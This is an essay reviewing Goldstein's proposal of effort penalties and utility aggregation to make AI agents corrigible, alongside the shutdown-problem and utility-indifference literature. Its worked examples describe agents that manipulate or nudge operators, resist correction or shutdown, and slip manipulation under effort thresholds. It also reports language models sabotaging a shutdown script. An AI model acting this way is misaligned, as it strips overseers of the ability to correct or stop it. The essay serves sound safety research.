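# Effort penalties as a defence against AI agents that manipulate humans into changing their goals

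## Why an agent might manipulate the people who can change it

An effort penalty is a rule that makes an AI agent give an action less weight because of the effort it takes. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in a draft written for a fellowship at the Center for AI Safety, proposed such a rule as a defence against manipulation. Here, an agent manipulates people when it uses means they would not endorse to get them to change it or leave it unchanged, whichever suits the agent. The penalty is meant to produce an agent that accepts a new goal when its operators offer one but does not try to get them to offer it.

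Most of the theory describes an agent by its utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number. The agent tries to maximise expected utility, which *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (Briggs 2014) defines as the average utility of an act's possible outcomes, weighted by the probability that the act leads to each one. An act with an even chance of a utility of 10 or 0 has an expected utility of 5, so the agent picks it over a certain 4. This literature uses words such as "want" and "prefer" as shorthand. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley 2024) points out that the agent only has to act as if it wanted something.

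Designers will sometimes give an agent the wrong utility function, and will then need to replace it or switch the agent off. Corrigibility means letting authorised humans do this without resisting or steering the change. The term entered the research literature in *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015). On their account, a corrigible agent tolerates or assists correction and does not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It also repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports them, and stays correctable as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

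### Losing by a change and gaining by one

An ordinary agent of this kind has a reason not to be corrigible. Goldstein gives the example of an agent that values each paperclip at 1. It has made 500 paperclips and will make 500 more if nobody interferes, but its operators now want staples. If they change its goal, the world will end up with 500 paperclips instead of 1,000. The agent evaluates that outcome with its current utility function, which gives staples no value, so it counts the change as a loss of 500. The loss is the same even if the agent learns that its operators had meant to ask for staples all along, so it still gains by hiding its real goal or talking them out of the change.

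The incentive can also run the other way. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, imagines an agent that thinks the right thing to do is equally likely to be baking cakes or killing people. It can ask its programmers which is right, and it already knows they will answer "cake". Suppose it can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. If it asks, it will bake the cake and score 1. If it does not ask, it will cause three deaths, each of which counts half, and score 1.5, so it does not ask. If it could instead bake three cakes or cause one death, asking would score 3 and not asking would score 1.5, so the agent would give up anything less than 1.5 to get the answer it wants.

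Armstrong's list of ways an agent could get the answer it wants is useful because many of them take little effort. An agent could choose whom to ask, wait until that person is tired, ask a leading question or use an ambiguous word. Bribes, threats and seizing the communication channel are at the far end of the list.

The same pattern appears in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to maximise a reward signal. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues treat influence over the reward function as an instrumental goal (a means to reward) whenever the agent can use that influence to raise the reward it observes. In one of their hypothetical cases, an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer designs its own update that keeps its reward at the maximum.

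### The shutdown button

Soares and colleagues studied the smallest version of the problem, an agent with a button that switches it off. They asked for a utility function that meets five requirements:

1. It makes the agent shut down when someone presses the button.
2. It gives the agent no reason to prevent the pressing of the button.
3. It gives the agent no reason to press the button itself, or to cause someone else to press it.
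4. It leads the agent to build subagents and successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. In all other respects it leads the agent to pursue its normal goal.

An obvious design is to reward the agent for accepting shutdown. The agent gets utility from its normal work while the shutdown button is unpressed, and a fixed amount for shutting down if someone presses it. Soares and colleagues proved that the agent has reason to give up some utility to keep the button unpressed if the reward is too low, or to get it pressed if the reward is too high.

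Suppose, for example, that normal work is worth 100 to the agent and that the programmers have a 50% chance of pressing the shutdown button. The agent can mislead them to move that chance to 10% or 90%, but the effort lowers the value of its normal work to 90. If shutdown is worth 70, honest behaviour is worth 85 on average, and misleading the programmers into leaving the button alone is worth 88. If shutdown is worth 110, honest behaviour is worth 105, and misleading them into pressing the button is worth 108. The agent does best by behaving honestly only when shutdown is worth between 77.5 and 102.5.

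That range depends on how much the agent loses by manipulating people. If it loses 1 instead of 10 by misleading the programmers, the range shrinks to between 97.75 and 100.25. Soares and colleagues note in a footnote that roughly correct compensation may be enough when this loss is large, but that the compensation has to be closer to the exact value as the loss gets smaller. Much of the case for effort penalties rests on this relation.

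Rewarding an agent too much for being shut down is risky, even though the agent ends up switched off. If it cannot reach its own shutdown button, it might deliberately do harm to make its programmers press it. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) accepts a mild form of this risk. It proposes agents whose only final goal is shutdown, and which do useful work because that is the easiest way to get shut down. The paper concedes that such an agent, asked for cute pictures of animals, might produce disturbing ones so that its users turn it off, but argues that the designers could then adjust its environment and start again. That is an adequate remedy for disturbing pictures, but it is much less reassuring when the agent can do serious damage before anyone reaches the button.

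Even without a special rule, manipulating its operators takes time and computation that an agent could otherwise spend on its main task. Thornley argues that this loss will not protect us, because an agent has to be patient to be useful, and a patient agent accepts losses now for gains later. For example, an agent that would rather discover 101 facts at the next step than 50 at this one will, under Thornley's conditions, give up the 50 to prevent a shutdown and so discover the 101. The more patient the agent, the more it will give up. Thornley therefore asks whether humans can ensure that manipulation would actually require a deliberately impatient agent to give up more than it is willing to. The same question applies to effort penalties.

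Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, questions whether useful agents would resist shutdown. He objects that Thornley's theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. The agent may still comply when asked, just as a dog that prefers to eat what it finds in the street may drop it on command. A request to shut down is also evidence that carrying on would do harm, and an agent with some concern for human preferences should take it into account. Thorstad also finds the experimental evidence thin. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that the next request for a problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models, all from 2025, got around the script in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply reduced this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only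 to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind then found that telling three leading models how to shut themselves down removed the resistance entirely.

The objection is strongest against Thorstad's target, the claim that agents will defy a clear request in a catastrophe. It is less relevant to manipulation, which Thorstad sets aside along with deception. Thorstad also drops the requirement that an agent not cause its own shutdown. An agent that respects every request may still influence which requests people make.

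### Utility indifference

If the wrong reward for being changed creates the incentive to manipulate, one remedy is to calculate the right one. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) begins with a person who has a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. An AI with ordinary goals has reason to take control of the detonator or the person. Utility indifference adjusts the agent's rewards so that it neither gains nor loses when humans change its goal. For the shutdown button, this means adding a correcting term that makes up for the reward the agent would have expected if nobody had pressed it. The term has to change with the agent's prospects, because a fixed amount becomes too small when those prospects improve.

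Soares and colleagues showed that an agent built this way will not give up any utility merely to change the chance of a press. They also found two faults in the design. First, the agent plans as if nobody will ever press the button, so it will not accept even a slight inconvenience to make the machines it builds obey a shutdown command. Second, it has a reason to arrange for the button to be pressed when it gets bad news. Suppose a coin toss will give the agent 10 units of utility for heads and none for tails. Watching the toss has an expected value of 5. Building a small arm that presses the button on tails raises that to 10, because the button then stays unpressed only on heads, and the agent is compensated for a press as if the coin had landed heads.

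*Corrigibility* left the problem open, but *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) presents agents that satisfy all five requirements. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) offers a method that meets every requirement except the one about subagents, which it handles with an extension.

### Why a penalty on manipulation is hard to write

A simpler defence would subtract utility whenever the agent manipulates someone, but it requires a definition of manipulation, and the agent would still gain from any manipulation the definition leaves out. Soares and colleagues rejected penalty terms because the agent would search for exotic ways to affect its programmers' beliefs that do not match the definition of deception. They thought it a mistake to build a system that runs such a search, even if they expected the search to fail.

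The problem takes its name from *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. In the article's example, designers tell an AI to make people happy, and it settles on giving them heroin. If they add a penalty for heroin, the best remaining plan is likely to be some other drug or trick with much the same effect, because whatever made heroin rank highly also makes similar options rank highly. According to the article, this is likely to recur when the AI selects actions by their consequences, the possible actions are too varied for anyone to describe all the relevant alternatives, and the AI lacks a complete account of what its designers value. Noughts and crosses avoids the problem because a programmer can check every square, but tax law is too complex for that. In a comment on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a reader recalls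 an early real case in which Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat, repeatedly found a nearby strategy after changes to the rules of a naval wargame.

Manipulation fits all of these conditions. An agent penalised for false statements can still mislead people with true ones, and if those are penalised too, it can still choose when to speak and to whom. Training the agent not to manipulate, instead of writing a definition of manipulation, does not clearly help. Thornley notes that an agent punished for blocking a button might learn to avoid only that, and could still make promises or threats, enlist other agents or set up a decoy button. Even a general aversion to such behaviour might be too weak to stop the agent when it has an unusually large opportunity.

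### Effort penalties and impact measures

An effort penalty does not require a way to recognise manipulation, but it relies on manipulation taking more effort than accepting a change that people freely offer. The effort measure could be computation, energy, the number of basic actions or the resources used. Goldstein is optimistic because people have some control over the difference in effort. They can make a change easy when they want it and block the easy routes when they do not.

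Impact measures, a related family of proposals, quantify how much an agent's action changes the world, or the agent's options in it, compared with a baseline such as the agent doing nothing. Effort is what the agent puts into the action, whatever the result. One well-chosen sentence to a programmer may take almost no effort and have a very large impact, while a long calculation that nobody reads takes a lot of effort and has little impact.

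One way to penalise effort is to have the agent maximise *U* − *λE*, where *U* is expected utility, *E* is effort and *λ* is the penalty per unit of effort. If *λ* is 2, a manipulation that takes 20 units of effort is worthwhile only if it raises expected utility by more than 40. In the shutdown example, this penalty would widen the range of safe payments. But for any fixed *λ*, the agent would still manipulate people if the gain were large enough.

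Under a budget, the agent instead maximises *U* among the plans for which *E* is no more than some limit *B*. It cannot choose a plan above the limit, however large the gain. But effort below the limit carries no penalty, so the budget does nothing to discourage a manipulation that fits within it. A tight budget also rules out honest work that takes a lot of effort.

Goldstein's own proposal uses an effort threshold. The agent values an action using both its present utility function and those it might come to have, unless the action takes more effort than the threshold, in which case it uses only the present one. Actions above the threshold remain available and carry no penalty, but the agent gives them no credit for any new goal they would bring.

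## Agents that count their future goals, and why they seek new ones

Goldstein's threshold rule only makes sense for an agent that gives some weight to goals it does not have yet. An ordinary agent gives such goals no weight, which is why the paperclip agent resists becoming a staple agent. Goldstein found an alternative in a theory about people whose values change.

### Choosing for changing selves

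In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) asks how people should decide when the decision may change what they value. In one of his main examples, Aneri can become a police officer or a conservation officer. Police work does not suit her present values, but she knows that police training tends to make people value conformity more. Pettigrew assigns police work a value of 3 to her now and conservation work a value of 5. If she joins the police, her new values will make police work worth 10. If she goes into conservation, her values will stay the same.

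Pettigrew treats this as a group decision among Aneri's past, present and future selves. She should use her present beliefs about what will happen, but average the utilities her selves give each outcome. He does not average beliefs because all the selves are seeking the same truth, and a rational person's present beliefs already take the available evidence into account, whereas values have no such common target. If Aneri ignores her past and gives her present self a weight of *w*, police work is worth 3*w* + 10(1 − *w*), and she should choose it if *w* is below 5/7. With equal weights it is worth 6.5, more than the alternative's 5.

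The average is meaningful only if all the utilities are on the same scale. Utility, like temperature, can be measured from any zero and in any unit, and Pettigrew shows that both must match across selves, because different choices bring different future selves into the average. He thinks people can manage this by comparing differences. Aneri might judge, for example, that the increase in her liking for police life is as large as her earlier preference for chocolate ice cream over vanilla. With an AI, the designers choose the numbers, and their choice greatly affects the average.

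### The paperclip agent accepts staples

Goldstein, in *Aggregating Utilities for Corrigible AI [Feedback Draft]*, applies the theory to AI, calling it utility aggregation. The draft dates from 2023 and belongs to *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship Midpoint Deliverables*, a collection of drafts that the fellows shared to get feedback. The Center for AI Safety describes the programme in *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023*.

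In Goldstein's version, each possible state of the world *s* includes two utility functions: *U*₀, which the agent has now, and *U*₁, which it will have later. They have weights *w*₀ and *w*₁, which add up to 1 and may differ from state to state. The aggregated expected value of an action *A* is

*V*(*A*) = Σ *P*(*s* | *A*) × [*w*₀*U*₀(*A*, *s*) + *w*₁*U*₁(*A*, *s*)],

where the sum runs over all the states and *P*(*s* | *A*) is the probability of a state if the agent takes the action. Ordinary decision theory is the special case in which *w*₀ is always 1.

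If the paperclip agent keeps its goal, its present and future utility functions are the same, and both give the final 1,000 paperclips a utility of 1,000. If it switches, it will spend its one remaining period of work making 500 staples, each worth 10 under the new function. This outcome has a utility of 500 under the present function, for the paperclips already made, and 5,000 under the new one, for the staples. With equal weights the average is 2,750, which is more than 1,000, so the agent accepts the change.

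Goldstein names two conditions for this to work. One is that the agent trusts its operators to install the goal they promise, and he suggests they could earn this trust through a good record or by explaining their plans. In the example, trust hardly matters if the worst outcome is that the switch fails and the agent goes on making paperclips. It matters more if the operators might install a different function. If that function gives each staple only 1, the outcome has an average of 500, so the agent accepts only if it thinks the chance of getting the promised function is above 22%.

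The other condition is sweetening, or replacing a utility function with one that gives more utility for the same work. With equal weights, the average of 500 and the new function's value must exceed 1,000, so the new function must assign the staples more than 1,500 in total, or more than 3 each. An agent offered 1 per staple, the same rate as for paperclips, will refuse the change.

The required rate also rises with the agent's past output, because the new function gives no credit for paperclips. An agent that has already made 10,000 paperclips will require more than 22 per staple. Goldstein suggests starting agents with "dull" utility functions to leave room for higher rates later, but that room may run out quickly. If the operators change the goal after every period of 500 items, each new goal has to offer more than three times as much utility per item as the last. After ten changes, the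 rate is over 59,000 times what it was at the start. These figures assume, as Goldstein does, that the agent gives no weight to its past goals. Pettigrew gives past selves some weight, but Goldstein argues that an AI that gave weight to its old goals would limit how far humans could change it.

Sweetening does not make the agent better at producing staples. An ordinary agent acts the same whether it gets 1 or 10 per staple, or gets 1 per staple with 2,000 added to the utility of every outcome. But with that constant added, the average for switching would rise from 500 to 1,500, and the paperclip agent would accept. Its willingness to change therefore depends on a choice of scale that has nothing to do with how good the new goal is.

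### The agent goes looking for sweeter goals

An agent that accepts new goals that would give it more utility also has a reason to seek them. Goldstein imagines a paperclip agent that could get 10 units of utility per paperclip instead of 1 if someone changed its utility function. If only humans can make the change, the agent has a reason to manipulate them into making it.

The incentive can be very strong. Suppose the agent spends all its remaining time persuading its operators to change its goal, and so ends up with only the 500 paperclips it has already made. Its present function scores these at 500 and its new one at 5,000, for an average of 2,750, while honest work would score 1,000. The operators lose half of the paperclips they could have had.

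An attempt that will probably fail can also be worthwhile. If the agent has a 1% chance of getting 1,000 per paperclip, the attempt is worth about 3,000, even allowing for the period wasted if it fails. Unlike an ordinary agent, which manipulates people to keep its goal, this one manipulates them to get a goal that gives it a higher score. It still has a reason to resist any correction that would not raise its score enough.

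Pettigrew found the same flaw in the human version and called it the Stoic objection. Under his theory with equal weights, people should often adapt their values to their circumstances, even when they could improve the circumstances instead. Suppose an oppressive society is worth 2 to someone's past and present selves, and they could bring about a less oppressive one worth 4 to all of their selves. If they could train their future self to value the oppressive society at more than 8, then under the theory they should do that and leave society as it is. Pettigrew calls some conclusions of this kind "monstrous". In a later paper, he applied his theory to the related problem that people may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it has changed their values.

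### Giving sweeter goals less weight

Pettigrew's answer is to give a future self less weight the further its values are from the present ones, at least on the outcomes the decision could lead to. One of his characters, Fernando, can commit himself now to giving a tenth of his pension to charity, but expects to become less generous by the time he retires. If his future self's weight depended only on how far away retirement was, a sufficiently selfish future self would always determine the decision. If the weight also falls as that self becomes more extreme, the lower weight can offset the larger utilities, but only if it falls fast enough. If the weight only halves when the future self's utilities quadruple, that self's influence on the decision still doubles.

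Goldstein works out how fast the weight has to fall in the paperclip case. Let *w* be the weight on the present goal and *X* the total utility that the new function gives to the staples. The agent is indifferent between keeping and switching when

1,000 = 500*w* + *X*(1 − *w*), which gives *w* = (1,000 − *X*)/(500 − *X*).

| Utility per staple | *X* | Weight on the present goal that makes the agent indifferent |
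|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | none |
| 1.6 | 800 | none |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 3 | 1,500 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 5,000 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 50,000 | 0.99 |

At 10 per staple the new goal gets a weight of about 0.11, and at 100 it gets about 0.01. In both cases its contribution exactly offsets the 500 paperclips that the agent loses by switching. The same formula applies to Pettigrew's example, where Aneri's figures give (5 − 10)/(3 − 10), or 5/7.

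The weight is right for only one forecast. Suppose the designers set it at 8/9, expecting the agent to make 500 staples worth 10 each. If the agent finds that it could make 600, switching becomes worth 1,111 and the agent has a reason to seek the change. If it could make only 400, switching is worth 889 and the agent has a reason to resist. The designers would have to keep adjusting the weight as the agent's prospects changed, much as they would with the correcting term in utility indifference.

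Goldstein thinks the main advantage of utility aggregation is its generality, because it is part of how the agent makes decisions, whereas utility indifference needs new adjustments for every new goal. But with these weights, his own method also needs a different weight for each new goal. Koen Holtman, an AI safety researcher who commented on Goldstein's draft, also disputed the criticism of utility indifference. He said the limit comes from the mathematics of Soares and colleagues, and that later indifference designs allow repeated changes.

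### What the weights can and cannot fix

Goldstein's Theorem 1 extends the formula to cases where the agent cannot be sure what its actions will lead to. Let *a* be the utility of the state in which the agent keeps its goal. Let *b* be the utility that the present function gives to the state in which the goal changes, and *c* the utility that the new function gives to that state. According to the theorem, the agent is indifferent when the weight on the present goal is

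*w* = (*ar* − *c*)/(*b* − *c*).

Here *r* is a ratio. The numerator is how much the chance of keeping the goal rises when the agent tries to keep it rather than switch. The denominator is how much the chance of a change rises when the agent tries to switch rather than keep the goal.

With only two possible states, these amounts are always equal. Suppose the goal has a probability *p* of changing if the agent tries to keep it and *q* if the agent tries to switch. The numerator of *r* is (1 − *p*) − (1 − *q*) = *q* − *p*, which is also the denominator. So *r* is 1, and the weight is (*a* − *c*)/(*b* − *c*), just as it was when the agent was certain.

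Let *m* be the weighted average of *b* and *c*. Trying to switch goals is then worth (*q* − *p*)(*m* − *a*) more than trying to keep the current one. If the weight makes *m* equal to *a*, this difference is zero, whatever *p* and *q* are.

A strength of the remedy is that the same weight removes the reward both for a guaranteed change and for a casual remark that raises the chance of a change from 10% to 11%. It should therefore work against low-grade manipulation, in which an agent takes many low-effort actions that each slightly raise the chance of a change it wants. The theorem assumes that *a*, *b* and *c* stay the same whichever action the agent takes. If manipulation instead uses up time that the agent could have spent making paperclips, the agent has even less reason to try it.

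No choice of weights can make the agent accept a change if the new function gives the changed state too low a value. In the example, the present function gives that state 500. If the new function gives it less than 1,000, every weighted average of the two is below the 1,000 needed for indifference, so no weight between 0 and 1 works. The formula gives a weight of −0.67 at *X* = 800 and 3.5 at *X* = 300. At *X* = 500, the plain switch from paperclips to staples at 1 each, the formula divides by zero because the average is 500 whatever the weight. The agent refuses all of these changes, including the plain switch, which its operators would most naturally ask for.

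This also undermines one of Goldstein's claims. He says that with suitable weights the agent will be more motivated to take up a "weak" staple goal, worth about 1 per staple, than a "strong" one worth about 10. But if the weak goal is worth exactly 1 per staple, switching to it is worth 500 at any weight, and switching to the strong goal is worth more than 500 if that goal has any weight. The weights can make the strong goal less attractive, but never less attractive than the weak one.

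### Agents that can rewrite their own goals

Holtman also pointed out that Pettigrew's ideas resemble earlier work by Everitt, Filan and colleagues in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). At every step in their model, an agent chooses both an action in the world and the utility function it will have at the next step. Utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, and later steps count for less.

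Such an agent's behaviour depends on how it evaluates the future. A "hedonistic" agent evaluates each future step with the utility function it will have by then. Everitt and colleagues proved that its best policy is to adopt a function that returns 1 whatever happens. In their example, a chess program finds a bug in its text interface that lets it make this change, after which it no longer needs to win. A "realistic" agent evaluates the future with its present function and foresees how a new function would change its behaviour. The realistic chess program leaves its utility function alone because it would win fewer games after the change. For the same reason, it resists designers who try to correct a badly chosen goal. The paper also describes an "ignorant" agent, which uses its present function but does not foresee that a new one would change its behaviour. It is indifferent to changing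 its function and may do so by accident.

Goldstein's agent lies between the realistic agent and the hedonistic one. It foresees that it will make staples after the switch, and it evaluates the result partly by its present goal and partly by its future one. If all the weight is on the present goal, the agent is realistic and resists correction, and if all the weight is on the future goal, it is hedonistic and seeks the most rewarding goal it can get. Everitt and colleagues note that their result also holds for hedonistic agents that foresee the change in their own behaviour.

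Their upper limit on utility would rule out goals of unlimited sweetness, but the weights would still need to vary. Suppose the chess program expects 0.6 per step from its present goal, and that its play would score only 0.1 by that goal if it adopted the function that always returns 1. It will refuse that function if the weight on its present goal is above 0.44. At the same weight, it will also refuse every useful correction that lowers its play to 0.1, because no new goal can offer more than 1. A fixed weight therefore cannot make the program accept such a correction and also refuse an empty goal that lowers its play no further. The weight has to depend on how sweet the new goal is, as in Goldstein's proposal.

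Even then, the designers may get the weights wrong. Goldstein agreed with a reader that the agent amounts to an ordinary one with a more complicated utility function, namely the aggregated one. If so, the agent will use its existing weights to evaluate any proposal to correct them, and may resist the correction for the same reason the original paperclip agent resisted staples.

An agent with exactly the right weights has no reason to seek or accept a change of goals. In *Model-based Utility Functions (2011)*, an earlier paper on self-modification, the agent changes itself only for a strict gain, because it has no reason to "go to the effort to self-modify for no improvement". Under that rule, Goldstein's indifferent agent would turn down every offer. The designers can avoid this by making the change slightly attractive. If they lower the weight on the present goal from 0.89 to 0.88 in the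 case of staples worth 10 each, switching is worth 1,040 and the agent accepts. But it would then also give up to 40 to get people to make the offer.

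## The effort threshold rule and the objections to it

Adjusting the weights reduces what an agent can gain from a new goal. Goldstein's second defence instead gives an action credit for a new goal only if the action takes little effort. He compares this to someone who would be glad to dance but won't work at it because they think weekly classes are uncool. He wants an AI to treat new goals the same way.

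Let *V*(*A*) be the aggregated value of an action, as before, and let *V*₀(*A*) be its expected value under the present utility function alone. If *E*(*A*) is the effort that the action takes and *t* is the effort threshold, the agent ranks its options by

- *V*(*A*), if *E*(*A*) < *t*
- *V*₀(*A*), if *E*(*A*) ≥ *t*.

The agent aggregates utilities when considering easy actions and behaves like an ordinary agent when considering hard ones. The effort figures below are in invented units.

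Goldstein measures the effort of actions rather than outcomes to avoid what he calls "effort laundering", in which an agent brings about one outcome as a side effect of another. For example, an agent might write a long report that its operators requested, and the report might also make them keener to change its goal. It would be hard to say how much of the effort went into influencing them. Measuring the effort of the whole action avoids that question, but someone still has to decide where one action ends and the next begins.

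The rule separates wanted changes from unwanted ones only if the wanted ones are easier, and Goldstein relies on the operators to make them easier. He accepts that the rule fails if an agent can rewrite its own utility function with little effort, and he thinks it is most promising against agents that would use a lot of resources to manipulate people.

This reasoning assumes the operators' wishes are fixed, but manipulation changes them. Once the agent has persuaded its operators to want the change, they will make it easy themselves. The protection therefore depends on how much effort the persuasion takes, and operators have less control over that than over access to a file. Even if they require a second person to approve every change, they cannot decide how persuadable that person is.

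### Three options under the rule

The paperclip agent from the earlier example now faces an effort threshold of 100 units. The weights are equal, and the agent may be switched to making staples worth 10 each. Accepting an offer takes 5 units of effort, while persuading the operators to make one takes 400 and always works. A nudge, such as a well-timed remark, takes 2 units and raises the chance of the switch by one percentage point. For simplicity, neither persuasion nor nudging takes time away from making paperclips.

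| Option | Effort | Goals that count | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the present goal | 0 | present and future (identical) | 1,000 |
| Accept an offered switch | 5 | present and future | 2,750 |
| Persuade the operators to offer the switch | 400 | present only | 500 |
| Nudge the operators | 2 | present and future | 1,017.5 |

In the first three rows, the agent behaves as Goldstein intends. It accepts the switch if someone offers it, but it will not spend 400 units to get the offer, because the result is worth only 500 under its present goal. Without the threshold, it would value successfully persuading its operators at 2,750 and would try to do so.

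Any threshold above 5 and no higher than 400 allows accepting and stops persuading. That range is wide, but it depends on the agent's abilities. *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes how a fix can work until the AI becomes more capable and gains new options, and it shows this happening several times in a story about an AI that gives people drugs. If a better model of its operators lets the agent persuade them with 60 units of effort instead of 400, a threshold of 100 no longer stops it.

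No threshold can exclude the nudge without also making the agent refuse the offer, because the nudge takes less effort than accepting the offer.

### Nudges below the threshold

Goldstein points out that the rule leaves room for low-grade manipulation, even if every action that guarantees a new goal takes a lot of effort. The nudge is worth 17.5 because it moves one percentage point of probability from an outcome worth 1,000 to one worth 2,750. It is worth the same whether the chance goes from 0% to 1% or from 40% to 41%, so the agent has as much reason to make the fortieth remark as the first. The nudge is worth more if the possible new goals give higher rewards. For example, if the operators might install a function that gives 100 per staple, the average value of switching is 25,250 and one percentage point of probability is worth 242.5.

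Goldstein replies by combining the threshold with a limit on sweetening. If a new goal cannot be enormously better than the old one, he argues, a small loss from manipulating will outweigh the slight increase in the chance of getting the new goal. But the threshold rule does not penalise effort below *t*, so the loss has to come from something else, such as the paperclips the agent could have made while choosing its words. With equal weights, a nudge is still worthwhile even if it takes as long as making ten paperclips.

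With the indifference weights, the agent gains nothing from the nudge, so any effort penalty deters it. But those weights also remove the reward for the 400 units of persuasion, so the threshold no longer blocks anything the agent had a reason to do. If the weights are exact, they alone produce all the deterrence that Goldstein attributes to effort.

The threshold is more useful when the weights are not exact, as when the designers put 0.88 on the present goal so that the agent accepts offers. A nudge then gains the agent 0.4. Without the threshold, persuading the operators would gain it 40, but with the threshold it would lose 500. The weights therefore make nudges almost worthless, and the threshold deters the larger schemes.

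However, some nudges, including several on Armstrong's list, take no extra effort. An agent that has to consult somebody anyway loses no paperclips by choosing the person most likely to agree. A gain of 0.4 is therefore enough reason to use such a nudge, just as a gain of 17.5 would be.

### Chains of cheap actions

The agent in the example could also make 50 nudges. If each adds one percentage point, the chance of the switch rises to 50%, and the total effort is 100 units. Evaluated separately, each nudge is below the threshold and worth 17.5, or 875 in all. But a single plan to make all 50 reaches the threshold, so the agent evaluates the plan by its present goal. The plan then has an even chance of producing 1,000 or 500 paperclips, so it is worth 750, a loss of 250. The agent would therefore reject the plan, but would still make all 50 nudges if it evaluated them one at a time.

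Goldstein notes that his proposal can violate the package principle for this reason. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) states the principle for bets: if an agent ought to pay *X* for one bet and *Y* for another, it ought to pay *X* + *Y* for the two together. Here the value of the package differs from the summed value of its parts by more than 1,000.

His remedy treats the agent as choosing at a series of times, each with a threshold. When the agent evaluates a plan that covers several times, it compares the total effort with the sum of the thresholds. For 50 steps with a threshold of 100 each, the sum is 5,000. The total effort of the 50 nudges is far below that, so the plan is worth 1,875. This is 875 more than honest work, the same total advantage as when the agent evaluates the nudges separately. The agent is consistent again, but only because it now approves of the manipulation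 whether it evaluates the nudges together or separately.

Summing also favours slow persuasion. The agent could spread the 400 units of persuasion over five days at 80 units a day, keeping each day's effort below 100 and the total below 500. The remedy also doesn't restore consistency in every case. A two-day plan that takes 150 units on the first day and 10 on the second gets credit for the new goal because its total of 160 is below 200, but the first day's work considered alone does not.

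The rule also has difficulty with plans that include ordinary work. Suppose making 500 staples takes ten days at 150 units of effort a day. A plan to accept the offer and then make the staples takes 1,505 units over eleven days, which is more than the summed threshold of 1,100. The agent would therefore evaluate the plan by its present goal and turn down an offer that it would have accepted as a single action. Raising the daily threshold to 150 solves this, but the agent can then put as much effort per day into manipulating people as into making staples, and the 400 units of persuasion fit into three days. The designers could count only the effort that goes into changing the goal, but they would then have to divide effort between outcomes, which is the problem Goldstein was trying to avoid.

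Since he allows a different threshold for each time, the designers could keep it at zero and raise it only while an authorised offer is open. The agent would then get no credit for nudges made beforehand. This looks like the most promising version of the idea, although it relies mostly on permission, rather than effort, to prevent manipulation. It also gives the agent a reason to prevent offers. While the threshold is zero, the agent evaluates everything by its present goal, and it can foresee that it will accept the offer and make 500 fewer paperclips. If there is a 10% chance of an offer, preventing it is worth 50 paperclips to the agent.

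### The jump in value at the threshold

A plan that is certain to get the switch is worth 2,750 if it takes 99 units of effort but 500 if it takes 100. An agent whose plan takes 101 units therefore has a strong reason to trim it slightly.

The jump can also discourage honest work. Suppose the agent has a 10% chance of being switched to staples whatever it does, and can make 100 extra paperclips with 150 units of effort while its operators decide. The extra work takes it over the threshold, so it considers only its present goal and values working at 0.9 × 1,100 + 0.1 × 600 = 1,050. Sitting idle takes no effort, so the agent counts the possible new goal and values idleness at 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 2,750 = 1,175. It therefore sits idle, although working would produce 100 more paperclips whether or not its goal changed. The rule was supposed to leave hard work alone, but it does so only when the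 agent expects to keep its goal. The indifference weights would correct this mistake too, by reducing the value of idleness to 1,000.

Goldstein suggests smoothing the jump. A smoothed rule values an action at

*k* × *V*(*A*) + (1 − *k*) × *V*₀(*A*),

where *k* is 1 for easy actions, 0 for hard ones, and somewhere in between for moderate ones. If *k* falls evenly from 1 at 50 units of effort to 0 at 150, trimming a plan by two units gains the agent only a little.

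But the smoothed version makes the effective limit depend on how attractive the new goal is. When staples are worth 10 each, persuasion that is sure to succeed is worth 500 + 2,250*k*, which is more than 1,000 as long as the persuasion takes less than about 128 units of effort. When staples are worth 100 each, the limit rises to about 148. With the sharp threshold, the limit stays at 100 however attractive the goal is. Smoothing also does not make the idle agent work, because 150 units of effort still reduce *k* to zero.

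### Whether searching for loopholes counts as effort

The obvious nearest unblocked strategy under an effort threshold is to find manipulation that takes slightly less effort than the threshold. Goldstein replies that looking for such a strategy itself takes effort, so a penalty on effort also rules out the search. He thinks this gives effort penalties an advantage over other penalties, which do not discourage the search, and this is probably the most interesting claim in the proposal.

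The claim holds only if *E*(*A*) includes planning. Goldstein defines *E*(*A*) as the effort of each action the agent is deciding between, and an agent normally searches for actions while it is deciding. By the time it compares a clever remark with honest work, it has already found the remark, and saying it takes 2 units.

The designers could treat thinking as a separate action and penalise it, but the agent would then have to decide whether to think before it knew what it would find. Halpern and Pass ran into a similar difficulty when modelling decisions that take computation into account. *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014) penalises players for the computation an action requires, but assumes they know these penalties without having to explore. Halpern and Pass write that the model could fairly easily penalise players for working out probabilities and utilities too, but that it would then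 be unclear what the best decision is for a player who does not yet have a probability. *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (2011) mentions a version in which a decision maker uses computation to enlarge the set of programs it can choose from, which is close to what a search for loopholes does. However, the framework in that paper covers only single decisions, and an agent can use the result of one search for months.

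Even when the designers count planning as effort, the agent incurs no penalty for a search that stays below the threshold. If finding an effective remark takes 90 units and making it takes 2, the total of 92 is below the threshold and the agent gets full credit for the new goal. A search that takes 500 units is above the threshold, so the agent will not undertake it just to get a more rewarding goal. But it may do much of the same work for its present goal. To write useful reports, for instance, it has to learn what its operators read and which arguments convince them. It can later use that knowledge to nudge them with remarks that take 2 units each.

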